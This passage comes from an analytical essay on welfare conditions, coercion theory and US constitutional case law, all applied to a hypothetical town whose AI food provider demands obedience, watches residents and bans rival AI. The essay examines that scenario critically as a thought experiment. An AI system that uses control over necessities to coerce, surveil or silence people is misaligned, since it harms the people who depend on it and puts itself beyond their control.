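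This makes the innocent explanation of the missing forms in Nebraska more likely, although Nebraska checks people at application and renewal, whereas Arkansas required them to report every month, at first only through a website. CBS News reports that among people who lost coverage in Arkansas, more than half delayed medical care and more than six in ten delayed taking medicines because of cost. Sommers and colleagues found in a 2020 follow-up that most of the coverage losses had reversed once the court ended the rule.

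Food stamps, which help low-income Americans buy groceries, are closer to the deliveries in the automated town. Adults under 50 without disabilities or dependent children could normally receive them for only three months in any three years unless they worked or trained for about 20 hours a week. Virginia suspended that limit after the 2008 financial crisis and brought it back in 2013. Colin Gray and colleagues, in *Employed in a SNAP?* (2023), linked the state's food-stamp records to its earnings records and compared people just under 50 with people just over 50. The two groups should be almost identical apart from the rule, so the rule probably caused any sudden gap between them at the age limit.

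The study found that the rule reduced participation in food support by 53% among adults subject to it and disproportionately removed homeless people. It found no effect on employment. Earnings records miss some informal work, and people near 50 may respond differently from 25-year-olds, so the study doesn't rule out every benefit.

Mead's argument implies better results than these, but in both states the obligation was mostly a form to complete, with little of the help he wanted alongside it. A fair test of his view would need a programme that found people jobs, and European unemployment systems come closer to that.

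### Sanctions on jobseekers in Europe

European benefit offices often assign claimants an adviser, suggest particular vacancies and reduce the benefit of someone who turns one down. Sanctions in these systems seem to move claimants into work faster.

In *How Effective Are Unemployment Benefit Sanctions?* (2013), Patrick Arni, Rafael Lalive and Jan van Ours used Swiss records to separate the effect of a warning from the effect of an actual benefit cut. Their statistical model allowed for the fact that officials don't choose whom to sanction at random. Warnings and cuts both made people find jobs faster, but also made more people leave the labour market. People who had been warned earned less in their next job, and those whose benefits had been cut also kept that job for less time. On balance, sanctions reduced later income.

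Germany has debated this publicly for years, partly because a 2019 constitutional ruling restricted deep benefit cuts. Writing for the country's Institute for Employment Research (IAB), Artmann, Bähr and colleagues (2026) assessed the draft of a tougher law in *Zum Referentenentwurf für ein Dreizehntes Gesetz zur Änderung des Zweiten Buches Sozialgesetzbuch*. They think stronger sanctions could well get more claimants to keep appointments and look for jobs, but warn that they could also lead to worse jobs and to people giving up on work.

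Much of their case rests on Wolf (2024), who studied how claimants respond to the risk of a sanction, whether or not they ever receive one. As the risk rose, people moved into regular employment faster. This effect kept growing for unskilled jobs but levelled off for skilled jobs once the risk was moderate. Average earnings over the five years after a claim began were highest when the risk was moderate. Moderate pressure may therefore help even the people under it, though stronger pressure may push them into the first job they can get.

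Those first jobs often don't last. Artmann and colleagues note that 35% of the regular jobs German claimants started in the first half of 2024 ended within six months, and only 54% paid enough to cover the household's needs. These figures cover all claimants, so sanctions may not be the cause, but the figures suggest that how quickly people start work is a poor measure of success by itself.

The effect of a cut's size is harder to study. Van den Berg and colleagues (2014) found that claimants moved into work faster after a penalty for breaking a duty, such as refusing a job, than after the smaller penalty for a missed appointment. But the two penalties are for different conduct, and nobody has compared a large and a small cut for the same breach. Artmann and colleagues add that very large cuts could leave people without electricity or, in individual cases, close to homelessness. Some households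 may also never apply for help they need because they fear the penalties, and existing research can't show how many.

The British government's own evidence is less favourable to sanctions. In 2023 the Department for Work and Pensions published *The Impact of Benefit Sanctions on Employment Outcomes*, a draft study it had earlier refused to release. The study compared sanctioned claimants of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people, with similar claimants who had not been sanctioned. The sanctioned group moved into work more slowly, and those who found work earned less.

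The British and German findings may both be right. A person who has just lost income may have trouble paying for a phone or a bus fare to an interview, while someone who has only heard about sanctions has lost no income. The British study looked at people who had been sanctioned, so it could not measure how the threat affected everyone else. It may also have missed problems, such as depression, that caused people both to break the rules and to struggle at work. On balance, the European evidence partly supports Mead. Conditions can change what people do, and some claimants gain from moderate ones, but the extra work is often worse paid and the people who lose money may be worse off.

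### Cash for going to school

An experiment in Malawi gives cleaner evidence because the researchers decided at random who faced a condition. Sarah Baird, Craig McIntosh and Berk Özler ran it in the district of Zomba in 2008 and 2009 and reported the results in *Cash or Condition?* (2011). They divided 176 local areas by lottery. In some areas, schoolgirls and their families received monthly payments, about $10 on average, only if the girl attended school at least 80% of the time. In others, they received similar payments with no condition. A comparison group received nothing.

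The condition kept more girls in school, as its designers intended. Unconditional cash also reduced dropout, but only by 43% as much as conditional cash did, and girls under the condition scored better in English reading. If schooling were the only goal, conditional cash would be the better choice.

Unconditional cash did more than conditional cash to prevent teenage pregnancy and early marriage. After two years, girls who received it were 27% less likely than the comparison group to have been pregnant and 44% less likely to have married. Its advantage came entirely from girls who dropped out of school during the programme. Conditional payments stopped when a girl left school, which might be when she most needed them, while a girl with unconditional payments still had some money of her own and less reason to marry for support.

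*When the Money Runs Out* (2019), a follow-up to the same trial, found that the effects of unconditional cash on pregnancy and marriage had disappeared two years after the payments stopped. But girls who had left school before the trial, and whom the researchers had offered only conditional cash, still had more education and fewer births than similar girls without it. This supports the use of conditions, at least when the required conduct leaves the recipient with something that lasts.

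The trial tested extra money for poor families, and failing the condition did not take away food a household had previously received. Even so, it shows that a programme can succeed on average while failing the people who break its rules. An evaluation that measured only school attendance would have missed those people.

### How many of the people cut off had complied?

Goodin's arithmetic about shirkers applies to any check on compliance. As an illustrative example, suppose a benefit has 1,000 recipients, of whom 920 comply with its conditions and 80 do not. The checks catch all 80, and they wrongly fail 10% of the people who comply. That is another 92 people, so the office cuts off 172 in total:

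80 + (10% of 920) = 80 + 92 = 172

Of those 172 people, 92 (about 53%) had complied. If the error rate falls to 1%, the office wrongly cuts off about nine people, roughly a tenth of everyone it penalises.

More frequent checks also produce more wrong decisions. Suppose an office with the lower error rate of 1% checks every month, as Arkansas did, and its mistakes are random. Someone who always complies then has about an 89% chance (0.99¹²) of getting through a year without a wrong decision, and more than 100 of the 920 compliers would fail at least one check. Real mistakes aren't random, though. People with no fixed address or no internet connection tend to have trouble every time, so the mistakes would harm fewer people, but harm them repeatedly.

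Appeals help more if support continues until someone decides them. A longer deadline also protects people who comply, but it means paying some non-compliers for a little longer. With 920 compliers and 80 non-compliers, a longer deadline looks worthwhile unless the payments are very expensive.

### If an AI did the checking

None of these studies involved an AI provider, and most of them measured whether people found work. That measure is of little use in the automated town, where there are hardly any jobs. The evidence about errors, threats and people left without support is more relevant, though it still comes from places where someone who loses a benefit can usually turn to an employer, a relative or a charity.

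An AI provider could eliminate most of the paperwork. Connecticut Public reports that Nebraska can confirm about three-quarters of people from existing data. A provider with access to medical files and delivery records could presumably confirm nearly everyone. It could have found McCreary's cancer diagnosis in his hospital records and applied the exemption before anyone called him. If the main objection to conditions were that offices lose forms, a competent AI provider would largely resolve it.

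But states require hours of work partly because they can check them against a payslip. A benefit office could hardly enforce a rule against criticising the governor, since it would have to pay people to listen to thousands of conversations. A provider whose systems already carry the town's messages could enforce such a rule cheaply. Curchin's worry about linked records would then extend to almost anything residents say or do near a device.

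Human officials also overlook some breaches. Artmann and colleagues cite research in which a German caseworker thought a sanction required too much paperwork for the effect it had. They expect officials in such cases to skip the sanction even when a claimant has broken a duty. This frustrates governments that want their rules enforced, but it gives claimants some room to make mistakes. An automated system would have no backlog and would be unlikely to overlook a small breach unless someone had designed it to.

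Better monitoring would not make every judgement accurate, either. Whether someone worked 80 hours has a right answer, but there may be none for whether a resident's joke about the supplier counts as the start of a rebellion. A system could record every word perfectly and still classify the joke badly. Cheaper monitoring would also encourage more frequent checks. If a provider checked each resident every day and wrongly failed one complier in a thousand at each check, about 280 of the 920 compliers in the illustrative example would fail at least once in a year, assuming again that mistakes were random.

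Wolf found that German claimants changed their behaviour when sanctions became more likely, even if they never received one. In the town, the provider might likewise rarely have to stop a van if residents knew it would detect almost any breach. An inspector could not tell from a low number of sanctions whether the conditions were easy to live with or nobody dared to test them, and would have to ask residents what they had stopped doing.

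## When is an offer of necessities a threat?

The town's provider could deny that it has threatened anybody. It has sent no soldiers, it charges nothing for the food, and households can decline the new terms. Whether this defence works matters because coercion can invalidate consent and reduce blame, as Kiener explains in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If the notice is coercive, a resident who signs a promise of obedience may not have to keep it, and one who informs on a neighbour under orders may be less to blame.

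### Worse off than what?

Some coercion uses physical force, as when a guard locks someone in a cell. The notice would have to work through a threat instead. Modern philosophical work on threats mostly starts from a 1969 paper by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. As Scott Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, restates it, one party coerces another out of an action roughly when:

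1. The first party threatens some consequence if the second does the action.
2. The first party does this to prevent the action, and expects the threat to make the action less attractive.
3. The second party knows about the threat and would rather comply than suffer the consequence.
4. The threat really does make the action less attractive.
5. The second party refrains, at least partly to avoid the consequence.

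A resident who stops criticising the provider to keep her deliveries easily meets the last four conditions. It is less clear that she meets the first, which requires the provider to "threaten" her. A bookseller who won't hand over a rare book until the customer pays also attaches an unwelcome consequence to not paying, but people don't normally call that a threat.

On the standard account, a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, while an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they accept. Philosophers call the situation against which "worse off" and "better off" are measured the baseline. Nozick used two baselines, what would normally happen and what morality requires. A robber who says "your money or your life" makes a threat on both, because the victim would normally keep their life without handing over money, and morality requires that they be able to.

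The two baselines give different answers in Nozick's best-known example. An owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave has done. One day he proposes to skip the next day's beating if the slave performs a task. Compared with what normally happens, this is an offer, because a slave who refuses gets the beating he would have got anyway. But nobody should beat or own him, so the proposal is a threat when compared with what ought to happen.

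Nozick thought that the slave faces a threat, but he could not use the moral baseline in every case. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, recounts Nozick's other case, in which a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands an unpleasant task as well. The dealer presumably has no moral duty to supply anything, so even the new terms are an offer on the moral baseline. Nozick counted them as a threat. He therefore used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which is the moral course of events for the slave and the usual one for the addict.

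In effect, this rule picks whichever baseline treats the recipient better. The notice would then be a threat if the deliveries used to come without conditions, or if the residents have a right to them. The town's deliveries did come without conditions, so Nozick's 1969 account makes the notice a threat even if nobody has a right to food. This favors the residents, but the account may be too broad, because the same reasoning seems to make an ordinary price rise a threat against regular customers.

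### Three tests and a drowning swimmer

Alan Wertheimer, who wrote a book on coercion in 1987, distinguished three ways of setting the baseline. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, summarises them. The statistical test is based on what would predictably happen without the proposal, the moral test on what the recipient has a right to, and the phenomenological test on how the proposal looks or feels to the recipient.

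Suppose a passer-by offers to rescue a drowning swimmer for $10,000. The swimmer would otherwise drown, so the statistical test makes this an offer. If the passer-by has a duty to rescue people, the moral test makes it a threat, because the passer-by is threatening to withhold help that the swimmer should get for free. But that duty is open to dispute. Anderson's *Notes to Coercion*, written for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that if refusing an easy rescue violates nobody's rights, a rescuer could demand an outrageous price without coercing anyone on a moral baseline.

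In the town, the result of the phenomenological test depends on what people are used to. Residents who have had free deliveries for ten years would probably experience the notice as a threat to their normal life, while refugees who arrived starving last night might experience the same terms as a rescue. Their feelings matter but are a poor guide by themselves, because a provider could make its terms feel generous by keeping people hungry first.

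Wertheimer thought the right baseline depends on why we are asking. According to Anderson's notes, Wertheimer's analysis needs the moral baseline for questions about wrongdoing and responsibility. Kiener describes a second part of the analysis, that the victim must be morally entitled to give in. A threat to trample someone's flowers does not entitle them to kill. By the same reasoning, a resident with hungry children may be entitled to sign a false statement praising the supplier, but not to help it kill a dissident under the same threat.

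### When refusing a benefit becomes a threat

Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, objected to using the normal course of events as the baseline. A merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than they expected, but has only made them a worse offer. *Coercion* (2026), a handout from the same course, explains Frankfurt's alternative, which is to ask what would have happened without the proposer's intervention. If the intervention leaves the recipient worse off, it is a threat.

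Whether the notice to the town is a threat or an offer depends on the alternative it is compared with, and it is hard to know which alternative is the right one. If the notice had not been sent, the vans would keep coming, so by that comparison it is a threat. It is an offer when compared with having no provider, because there would then be no vans. But if the provider had never existed, the town might still have its farms and not need the vans.

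Another of Frankfurt's ideas fits the town better. Refusing to provide a benefit can be a threat when the proposer has the recipient in their power. This requires that the recipient can't readily get the necessity elsewhere, would suffer a significant loss of welfare without it, and faces an unfair or improper price. His example is a drug supplier who will sell to a dependent addict only if the addict beats somebody up. By contrast, a robber's victim with magic boots that could carry him instantly to safety is not in the robber's power.

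The residents depend on the deliveries and would suffer badly without them, so the only open question is whether the price is improper. A small charge for groceries would be an ordinary sale, even from the only shop in town. A demand for obedience in everything looks improper because it is unrelated to the cost of the food and has no upper limit. But "improper" is a moral word, and a provider that thought obedience a fair price would not accept Frankfurt's conclusion.

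Frankfurt also used "coercion" in a stricter sense than most people do, applying it only when a threat works on a desire that the victim cannot control and does not want to act on. A father who calmly decides that feeding his children matters more than speaking at a meeting acts under duress, but Frankfurt would not say he was coerced. Frankfurt also did not think the source of the pressure affects a person's freedom. In his view, someone who avoids a road because a man on the hillside will start an avalanche is no less free than someone who avoids it because the snow will fall by itself.

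### Offers and threats in one envelope

A proposal can be both a threat and an offer, because it sets one outcome for people who refuse and another for people who accept. In Frankfurt's example, a judge tells a convicted thief to pay a $50 fine or spend ten years in prison. The judge threatens prison, but also offers a bargain, because $50 is far less than the court could fairly demand.

Suppose each household in the town receives ten boxes of food a week. The provider now promises twelve boxes to those who obey and none to those who don't. Compared with the old deliveries, households that obey gain two boxes and those that don't lose ten, so the proposal is both an offer and a threat, which philosophers sometimes call a "throffer". A provider could advertise the two extra boxes and make the penalty for refusing less prominent.

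If the first ten boxes were guaranteed, hardly any residents would accept unlimited instructions in exchange for two extra, so most of the pressure must come from the risk of losing the ten. Bonuses on top of a secure floor are therefore much less worrying than bonuses that come with a risk of losing it.

### Who closed off the alternatives?

Zimmerman tries to explain why the slave owner's proposal is coercive without first settling anyone's rights. He keeps the expected course of events as the baseline and concedes that the owner makes a genuine offer, since the slave would rather have the choice than a certain beating. But he thinks an offer is still coercive if the recipient would strongly prefer a different starting point, that starting point is feasible, and the proposer actively prevents the recipient from having it. The slave would much rather be free, and the owner prevents that,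 even if someone else originally enslaved him.

Zimmerman tests this with an imagined island that has two factories, both offering terrible jobs. The owner of one factory kidnaps a man from the mainland, leaves him on the beach, and returns the next day to offer him work as an alternative to starving. In a second version, the other factory's owner makes him the same offer before the kidnapper returns. Zimmerman thinks both employers exploit the man, but only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper cut him off from better work.

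Other cases are closer to how a provider might gain control. Zimmerman is inclined to say that someone who quietly corners the market in penicillin and then charges a sick person an outrageous price coerces that person. If the seller had the only penicillin because an accident destroyed everyone else's, charging the same price would be exploitative but not coercive. He also thinks intention sometimes matters. A prosecutor who brings a serious charge because the evidence supports it can later offer a plea bargain without coercion. But a prosecutor who brings the charge on weak evidence just to frighten the defendant into a bargain makes a coercive offer.

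A provider that bought up the town's farms to control its food supply would clearly be like the penicillin monopolist. One that sold cheaper food until the farms closed, and only later noticed the leverage it had gained, is harder to classify, partly because the residents chose the cheaper food.

The ban on rival AI keeps residents from another source of food today, whatever happened to the farms, so some of this history is not needed to show coercion. On Zimmerman's account, even a provider that arrived as a rescuer during a famine would be making a coercive offer if it made food conditional on obedience and stopped people from building a system that could feed them, assuming they could feasibly build one. The provider could not reply that allowing competition would be too great a burden, because Zimmerman does not count burdens on the proposer against feasibility when the proposer is preventing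 the alternative. Safety might still justify a ban, but the offer would still be coercive.

### Obey and eat: four baselines

Whether the notice is a threat depends on the baseline and the town's history. In one possible history, drought had ruined the farms and emptied the workplaces before any AI arrived, and the residents were going hungry. In the other, the town lived on its farms and jobs until the provider displaced them. The table compares a household that refuses the terms, and so gets no deliveries, with each baseline.

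| Baseline | Drought ended the old livelihoods | The provider displaced them |
|---|---|---|
| Life before AI | Offer: the household was already hungry | Threat: the household could feed itself |
| Life with no provider now | Offer: there would be no deliveries | Offer: there would be no deliveries, and the farms are gone |
| Deliveries as they have been | Threat: the food used to come without conditions | Threat: the food used to come without conditions |
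| What people are owed | Threat only if the provider has a duty to feed them | Threat if the provider must make good what it took away |

Displacement changes the answer in the first row but not in the second, which is why the second baseline suits a provider. Comparing the offer with how people would live if the provider vanished tomorrow takes their dependence as given, even if the provider caused it. Anyone modeling bargaining between humans and AI has to make a similar choice when specifying what each side gets if talks fail.

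The provider could manipulate the third row, even though it looks safest for the residents. It might stop all deliveries without explanation, wait until hunger had become normal, and then offer to resume them in return for obedience. Zimmerman discusses a dictator who similarly takes away all civil rights and then returns them one by one as rewards. His account handles the case well, because the dictator removed people from the situation they preferred. The passage of time could have the same effect. Children who grew up under the notice would see it as normal for disobedient households to go hungry, so repeating the rule would leave them no worse off than they expected to be.

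In the fourth row, displacement strengthens the residents' claim but does not prove it. Lovett (2024) notes in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion* that people often reduce one another's options innocently. For example, someone who opens a good coffee shop may put another out of business without wronging its owner. By that standard, a provider that undercut the town's farms might owe the farmers nothing.

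Losing one livelihood, however, is different from losing every livelihood at once. Garnett (2018), in *Coercion*, suggests that buying land, though normally rightful, may become wrongful when it leaves someone else completely hemmed in. A provider that took over a town's last independent source of food could likewise be acting wrongfully, even if each step was lawful. It would then owe people some way to live that did not depend on its permission, or at least food on terms they could reasonably accept.

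### Does a moral baseline assume the answer?

A provider could accept all of this and still object to the fourth row. The moral baseline makes the notice a threat only if the residents already have a right to the food, which is what the two sides disagree about. Calling the notice coercive would then only restate the residents' position in more alarming terms.

Defenders of markets face the same objection. Zimmerman quotes Nozick's later claim that a worker who must take a job or starve still chooses voluntarily if everyone else acted "within their rights". By that definition, nobody can tell whether the job market is coercive without first deciding whether its distribution of property is just. Zimmerman remarks that by then nobody would care about the answer. He thinks people object to coercion because it takes away freedom, so a definition should mention freedom, not only a prior wrong.

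But some cases are hard to tell apart without appealing to rights. Garnett compares two pharmacists who each refuse to hand over urgently needed medicine for less than $50. One runs a private business and charges a fair price, while the other has a public job that requires giving the medicine away, and is demanding a bribe. Both patients face the same choice, but only the second seems to have a claim to get the money back. Zimmerman has a similar problem with the case of someone who takes a car and will return it only in exchange for a favour. The offer is plainly coercive if the taker stole the car, but Zimmerman admits he isn't sure whether it is coercive if the taker owned the car and was recovering it from a thief.

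The objection also overstates how much a moral baseline assumes. The residents can argue separately for a right to food, from Shue's account of subsistence or from the loss of the farms, and then use that right to show that promises made under the notice do not bind. This argument isn't circular, but it does require them to show that the provider in particular owes them the food. Garnett notes that, on a rights-based account, a person's claim to help from society at large does not show that a particular employer coerces them.

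On some moral accounts, making food conditional can be wrong even if the recipient has no right to the food. Kiener describes the view that a proposal can be illegitimate because of how it connects two things, even when each would be acceptable alone. Anyone may report a crime to the police, but someone who threatens to report it unless the criminal enrols in a medical trial is a blackmailer. In the same way, a provider might be free to stop its deliveries altogether and still do wrong by making them depend on political silence. Courts that review conditions on public benefits also have to decide what people would otherwise have been entitled to, and sometimes whether the condition is related to the benefit.

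### Coercion as a wrong and as a harm

Garnett's own answer is that both sides of the dispute are partly right, because the word "coercion" stands for two ideas. One marks out a kind of wrong, which makes promises void and excuses people who gave in. Garnett agrees that this idea depends on rights. The other marks out a way for a person's life to go badly, which is to live under somebody else's will. When this happens through a person's options, it has three parts:

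1. She acts because she believes that nothing else will save her from something intolerable.
2. Someone else has deliberately helped to make that true, or to make her believe it, so that she will act in this way.
3. That person's reasons for wanting her to act are not just the reasons that move her.

None of the three mentions rights. Garnett applies them to a man in extreme poverty who sells a kidney for $1,000 because he sees no other way to avoid starving. The buyer did not cause his poverty and may not owe him anything, so the sale might not be coercive in the first sense, but it is coercive in the second because the man has to serve the buyer's purpose to survive. If the buyer paid a million dollars, the deal would be much less exploitative, but the man would have just as little choice about accepting.

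The resident who stops criticising the supplier meets all three conditions. She keeps quiet because her family would otherwise go hungry, the provider created that risk by sending the notice, and she does not share its interest in a quiet town. Better food would not change this. The result would be different if the provider told her to boil her water during a cholera outbreak, purely to protect her health, and she did it for the same reason. Their purposes would match, so she would not be subject to a will foreign to her own.

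This gives the residents a complaint even if they lose the argument about rights, though a weaker one. Something bad has happened to them, which someone must weigh against the good of being fed, but it doesn't follow that the provider has wronged them or that the promises they made are void. A strict believer in rights could agree that life in the town is bad and still find no reason to forbid the arrangement.

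Garnett also argues that a worker with two acceptable job offers is subject to neither employer's will, because he can refuse either one. A second food supplier would free the town's residents in the same way if its terms were tolerable, but if it also demanded complete obedience, they would still have to obey one supplier or the other.

### The provider's power

Anderson thinks that most of these accounts focus too much on the victim's choices and too little on the coercer. A robber and a police officer can both say "do this or I'll shoot". The officer may be fully justified, but both use the same technique, and Anderson argues that people need a word for it that doesn't depend on whether they approve of its purpose. A state claims the right to stop private groups from enforcing even noble aims by threats, and that claim is hard to explain if only wrongful threats are coercive. On this view,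 an AI provider that used threats would be coercing people even if it sincerely wanted the best for everyone in the town.

*The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (2010), a later paper by Anderson, describes the tradition that began with Nozick as a "pressure" approach because it focuses on how threats press on someone's will. Kiener summarises the alternative, on which one person coerces another by using a large difference in power to constrain or alter what the other can do. This account requires neither a baseline nor a prior right to food.

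This view of coercion also helps explain why threats work. Carrying out a threat usually leaves the coercer worse off and brings no direct benefit once the victim has refused, so a clever victim might expect a rational coercer to back down. Anderson points out that the victim has less reason to expect this when the coercer is much more powerful, because the coercer then loses little by imposing the punishment. The provider in the earlier example would even gain by carrying out its threat, since it saved 10 a week on each resident it cut off, so residents would have good reason to believe it.

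A baseline compares two situations at a single moment, but a coercer can come back. Anderson notes that coercers choose their targets, look for weaknesses and raise their demands when it suits them, and that a victim who gives in may make them stronger next time. Handing over food to survive a storm deals with the storm, but obeying this week's instruction doesn't end a resident's problem, because it shows that she will probably obey next week's.

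Anderson's central cases involve force and violence, and he treats economic power as an extension of them that still needs working out. Any account of coercion that doesn't rely on rights must also avoid finding coercion everywhere. The Substack post *Are Markets Coercive?* raises this problem for Robert Hale, an American law professor who argued in 1923 that property is coercive because the state enforces an owner's power to exclude others. The post objects that, by Hale's reasoning, a person who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the patient who will die without it. Anderson can reply that the reluctant donor, unlike a provider who uses food to make recipients do something, isn't using the kidney to make the patient do anything.

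Lovett appeals to equality to explain why such a use of power is wrong. For example, an inventor might have a cure for a fatal disease and refuse to sell it, but give it to any patient who beats up the inventor's rival. Patients who would otherwise have died have an extra option, and some may be glad of it. Lovett holds that the inventor still wrongs them by putting them under a power they cannot match. Residents of the drought-stricken town could make the same complaint, even though the provider saved them from hunger and half of the baselines in the table count against them.

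Lovett adds that making a threat normally increases a person's power, because the threatener has already accepted the risk of arrest, public anger and retaliation and has little more to lose by going through with it. A company in an ordinary country would run those risks by sending the notice, but a provider that also controlled the police and the courts would not. Such a provider would therefore have had nearly as much power over the residents the week before, when the food still came without conditions.

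## Which conditions does the law forbid?

Courts have had to decide which conditions a government may attach to its help, even though philosophers have not agreed on a baseline, because someone whose benefit has stopped needs a ruling. Nearly all of these decisions concern governments, and applying them to a company or an AI system that feeds a town takes an extra step.

### Trading a benefit for a right

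American constitutional law lets elected politicians decide whether to provide most welfare. But under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, a government that may refuse a benefit altogether may not always make people give up a constitutional right to get it. The US Supreme Court usually endorses the slogan that government cannot do indirectly what it cannot do directly. Kathleen Sullivan, in *Unconstitutional Conditions and the Distribution of Liberty* (1989), quotes the opposite slogan, "the greater power to deny includes the lesser power to grant upon condition", which implies that a government free to refuse help can offer it on any terms it likes.

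One leading case closely resembles the town's ban on rebellion. California exempted war veterans from some property tax, and in 1954 it added an oath to the application form. Applicants had to declare that they did not advocate overthrowing the government by force or supporting a foreign enemy in a war. Two veterans who crossed out the oath lost the exemption and sued. The state argued that it could withhold a mere "bounty" as it pleased. The U.S. Supreme Court replied in *Speiser v. Randall* (1958) that refusing the exemption because of what someone said would deter speech just as a fine would.

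The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that California could refuse the exemption to people whose advocacy was itself a crime, but it objected to the procedure. California made each veteran prove that he was not a subversive, and a man who doubts that he can prove it will avoid saying anything that sounds disloyal. The Court held that the state had to prove its case. By that standard, the town's provider could stop the vans only after proving that a household had rebelled, and it could not require families to prove their loyalty every week.

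The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963) extended similar protection to religion. Adell Sherbert, a Seventh-day Adventist in South Carolina, lost her job because she would not work on Saturday, her sabbath. She found no other job that left Saturdays free, and the state refused her unemployment benefits for turning down suitable work. The majority thought that making her choose between her faith and her benefits burdened her religion as much as a fine for Saturday worship would. The state needed a compelling reason but offered only a fear of fraudulent claims, with no evidence of any. South Carolina also protected workers who objected to Sunday shifts, which made its treatment of Sherbert look worse.

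Justice Harlan dissented, arguing that the state had treated Sherbert like anyone else who was unavailable for work for personal reasons, and that the ruling forced it to favour religious reasons over all others. He had a point, because if the town's provider had to excuse residents from an instruction on religious grounds, a resident with an equally serious but secular objection might still go hungry.

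The U.S. Supreme Court stated the general rule most clearly in *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972). Robert Sindermann taught at a public college in Texas on one-year contracts. After he publicly criticised the college's governing board, it declined to renew his contract and gave no official reason. He had no formal right to another year, but the Court held that this did not defeat his claim, because a government that may deny a benefit for many reasons still may not deny it to punish protected speech. Sindermann still had to prove that his criticism was the real reason. Proving a similar motive could be very hard for a resident whose deliveries stopped with a message about a "temporary shortage".

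*Perry* also helps people who have relied on a benefit for a long time. Sindermann said the college had an unwritten tenure system and pointed to a faculty guide that encouraged teachers to feel their jobs were permanent. The judges agreed that such shared understandings could entitle him to a hearing, though not necessarily to the job. Ten years of unconditional deliveries might give the town's residents a similar claim to hear the reasons and respond before the food stops.

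### When courts let the condition stand

Sherbert and Sindermann could each have kept the benefit by giving in. The Supreme Court did not count this against them, but it has done so with claimants in other cases.

Barbara James, a mother in New York, received welfare for her young son Maurice. In 1969 she refused to let a caseworker visit her at home, but offered to answer relevant questions elsewhere. The city ended her payments. In *Wyman v. James* (1971), a U.S. Supreme Court majority found no unlawful search, because nobody had forced their way in and James's refusal was not a crime. "The choice is entirely hers," the majority wrote, comparing her to a taxpayer who declines to prove a deduction and therefore pays more tax.

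Sherbert would have lost under the same argument, because she was also free to refuse. The majority's better argument was that the visit was reasonable even if it counted as a search. The caseworker had to give notice, come during working hours, and not force entry or snoop. The visit was to check that a dependent child was getting the help. The opinion leaves open whether a dawn raid on welfare recipients would be lawful. An AI provider that listened in on every kitchen in town all day would be much closer to the raid than to the visit.

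Justice Douglas, dissenting, asked whether a government could use its spending to "buy up" constitutional rights. He suspected that the judges would have given more protection to a rich farmer paid not to grow crops.

*Lyng v. UAW* (1988) is the more worrying precedent for the town because it concerned food. In 1981 Congress had changed the food stamp rules so that a household could not join the programme while a member was on strike. Households already receiving food stamps kept them but got no increase when the striker's wages stopped. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule five to three. The majority said that strikers had a right to associate but the government had no duty to fund it, and that Congress could reasonably want to stay neutral between unions and employers. OnLabor's *snap for strikers* describes the exclusion as still in force.

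The trial court had found that one striker gave up his job and his union membership to get food stamps. Justice Marshall pointed out in dissent that a person who quit a job without good cause lost food stamps for 90 days, while a striker lost them for as long as the strike lasted, even if the employer had hired a permanent replacement. Because a striker's children were as hungry as anyone else's, he could not see how the rule directed food to the people who needed it most.

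The argument from neutrality in *Lyng* depends on the government being a third party to the dispute. The town's provider could cite the case and say that it merely declines to subsidise its opponents, but if residents refuse an instruction together, the provider is a party to the dispute and is stopping their food to try to win it. The families in *Lyng* also had other possible sources of food, such as union strike funds, which the town doesn't have.

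### Inside the programme or outside it?

Whether the government is penalising a right or just declining to pay for it depends on how one describes the benefit. More recent cases use a different distinction, which the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026) explains. A condition is usually acceptable if it defines what the programme pays for, but suspect if the government uses the money to control what recipients say or do outside the programme.

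The government could therefore forbid family planning projects from using its grants for abortion counselling. But when it funded groups that fought HIV and AIDS, it could not require them to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because they would have had to hold that view in everything they did. The Congressional Research Service concedes that the line is not always clear. In the town, a rule against reselling free medicine would clearly fall inside the programme, while an instruction not to criticise the provider at dinner would fall outside it. The provider could get around this limit if it were allowed to define its programme as "food for loyal households", but a court that accepted such a definition would be abandoning the distinction.

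Thomas McCoy points out in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Unconstitutional Conditions Doctrine* that if the government could constitutionally forbid some conduct outright, it may also make a benefit conditional on avoiding that conduct. For example, a condition against blowing up delivery vans takes away no right, because nobody has a right to do that. This settles whether the provider may object to the conduct, but not how much food it may withhold in response.

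### Pressure on states and pressure on people

The U.S. Supreme Court had long said that a financial inducement might be so strong that it became compulsion, but it first found one that was in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012). Congress had expanded Medicaid and threatened states that refused to take part with the loss of all their existing Medicaid money, which was over 10% of a typical state's budget. The lead opinion called this "economic dragooning" that left states with no real option but to agree. After the ruling, states could still join the expansion, but Congress could not take away their existing funding if they stayed out.

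The lead opinion objected to the amount at stake, and also to Congress attaching what was really a new programme to an old one that states had come to depend on. In an earlier case, Congress had withheld some highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. That money came to less than half a percent of South Dakota's budget, and the Supreme Court called the pressure mild.

The town's notice has both features that troubled the judges in 2012. It attaches new terms to deliveries people already depend on, and it puts at risk nearly everything they live on. But the residents might not be able to use the ruling. The Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling is still the only Supreme Court decision to strike down a funding condition as coercive, and that some lower courts doubt whether it protects private recipients at all, because its purpose is to preserve the independence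 of states. A family that could lose all its food may therefore have less protection under American law than a state that could lose a tenth of its budget.

The requirement of clear notice is more useful to the residents because it also covers private recipients. People must be able to find out what a condition requires before they accept it. In a 2026 case about a prisoner's religious rights, the Supreme Court added that prison officers were not personally liable under funding terms that only their employer had accepted. The condition "Obey our instructions" is weak on both notice and consent. Nobody can knowingly accept an instruction that the provider has not yet thought of, and a father's signature for the household does not establish his adult daughter's consent.

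### Is coercion even the right test?

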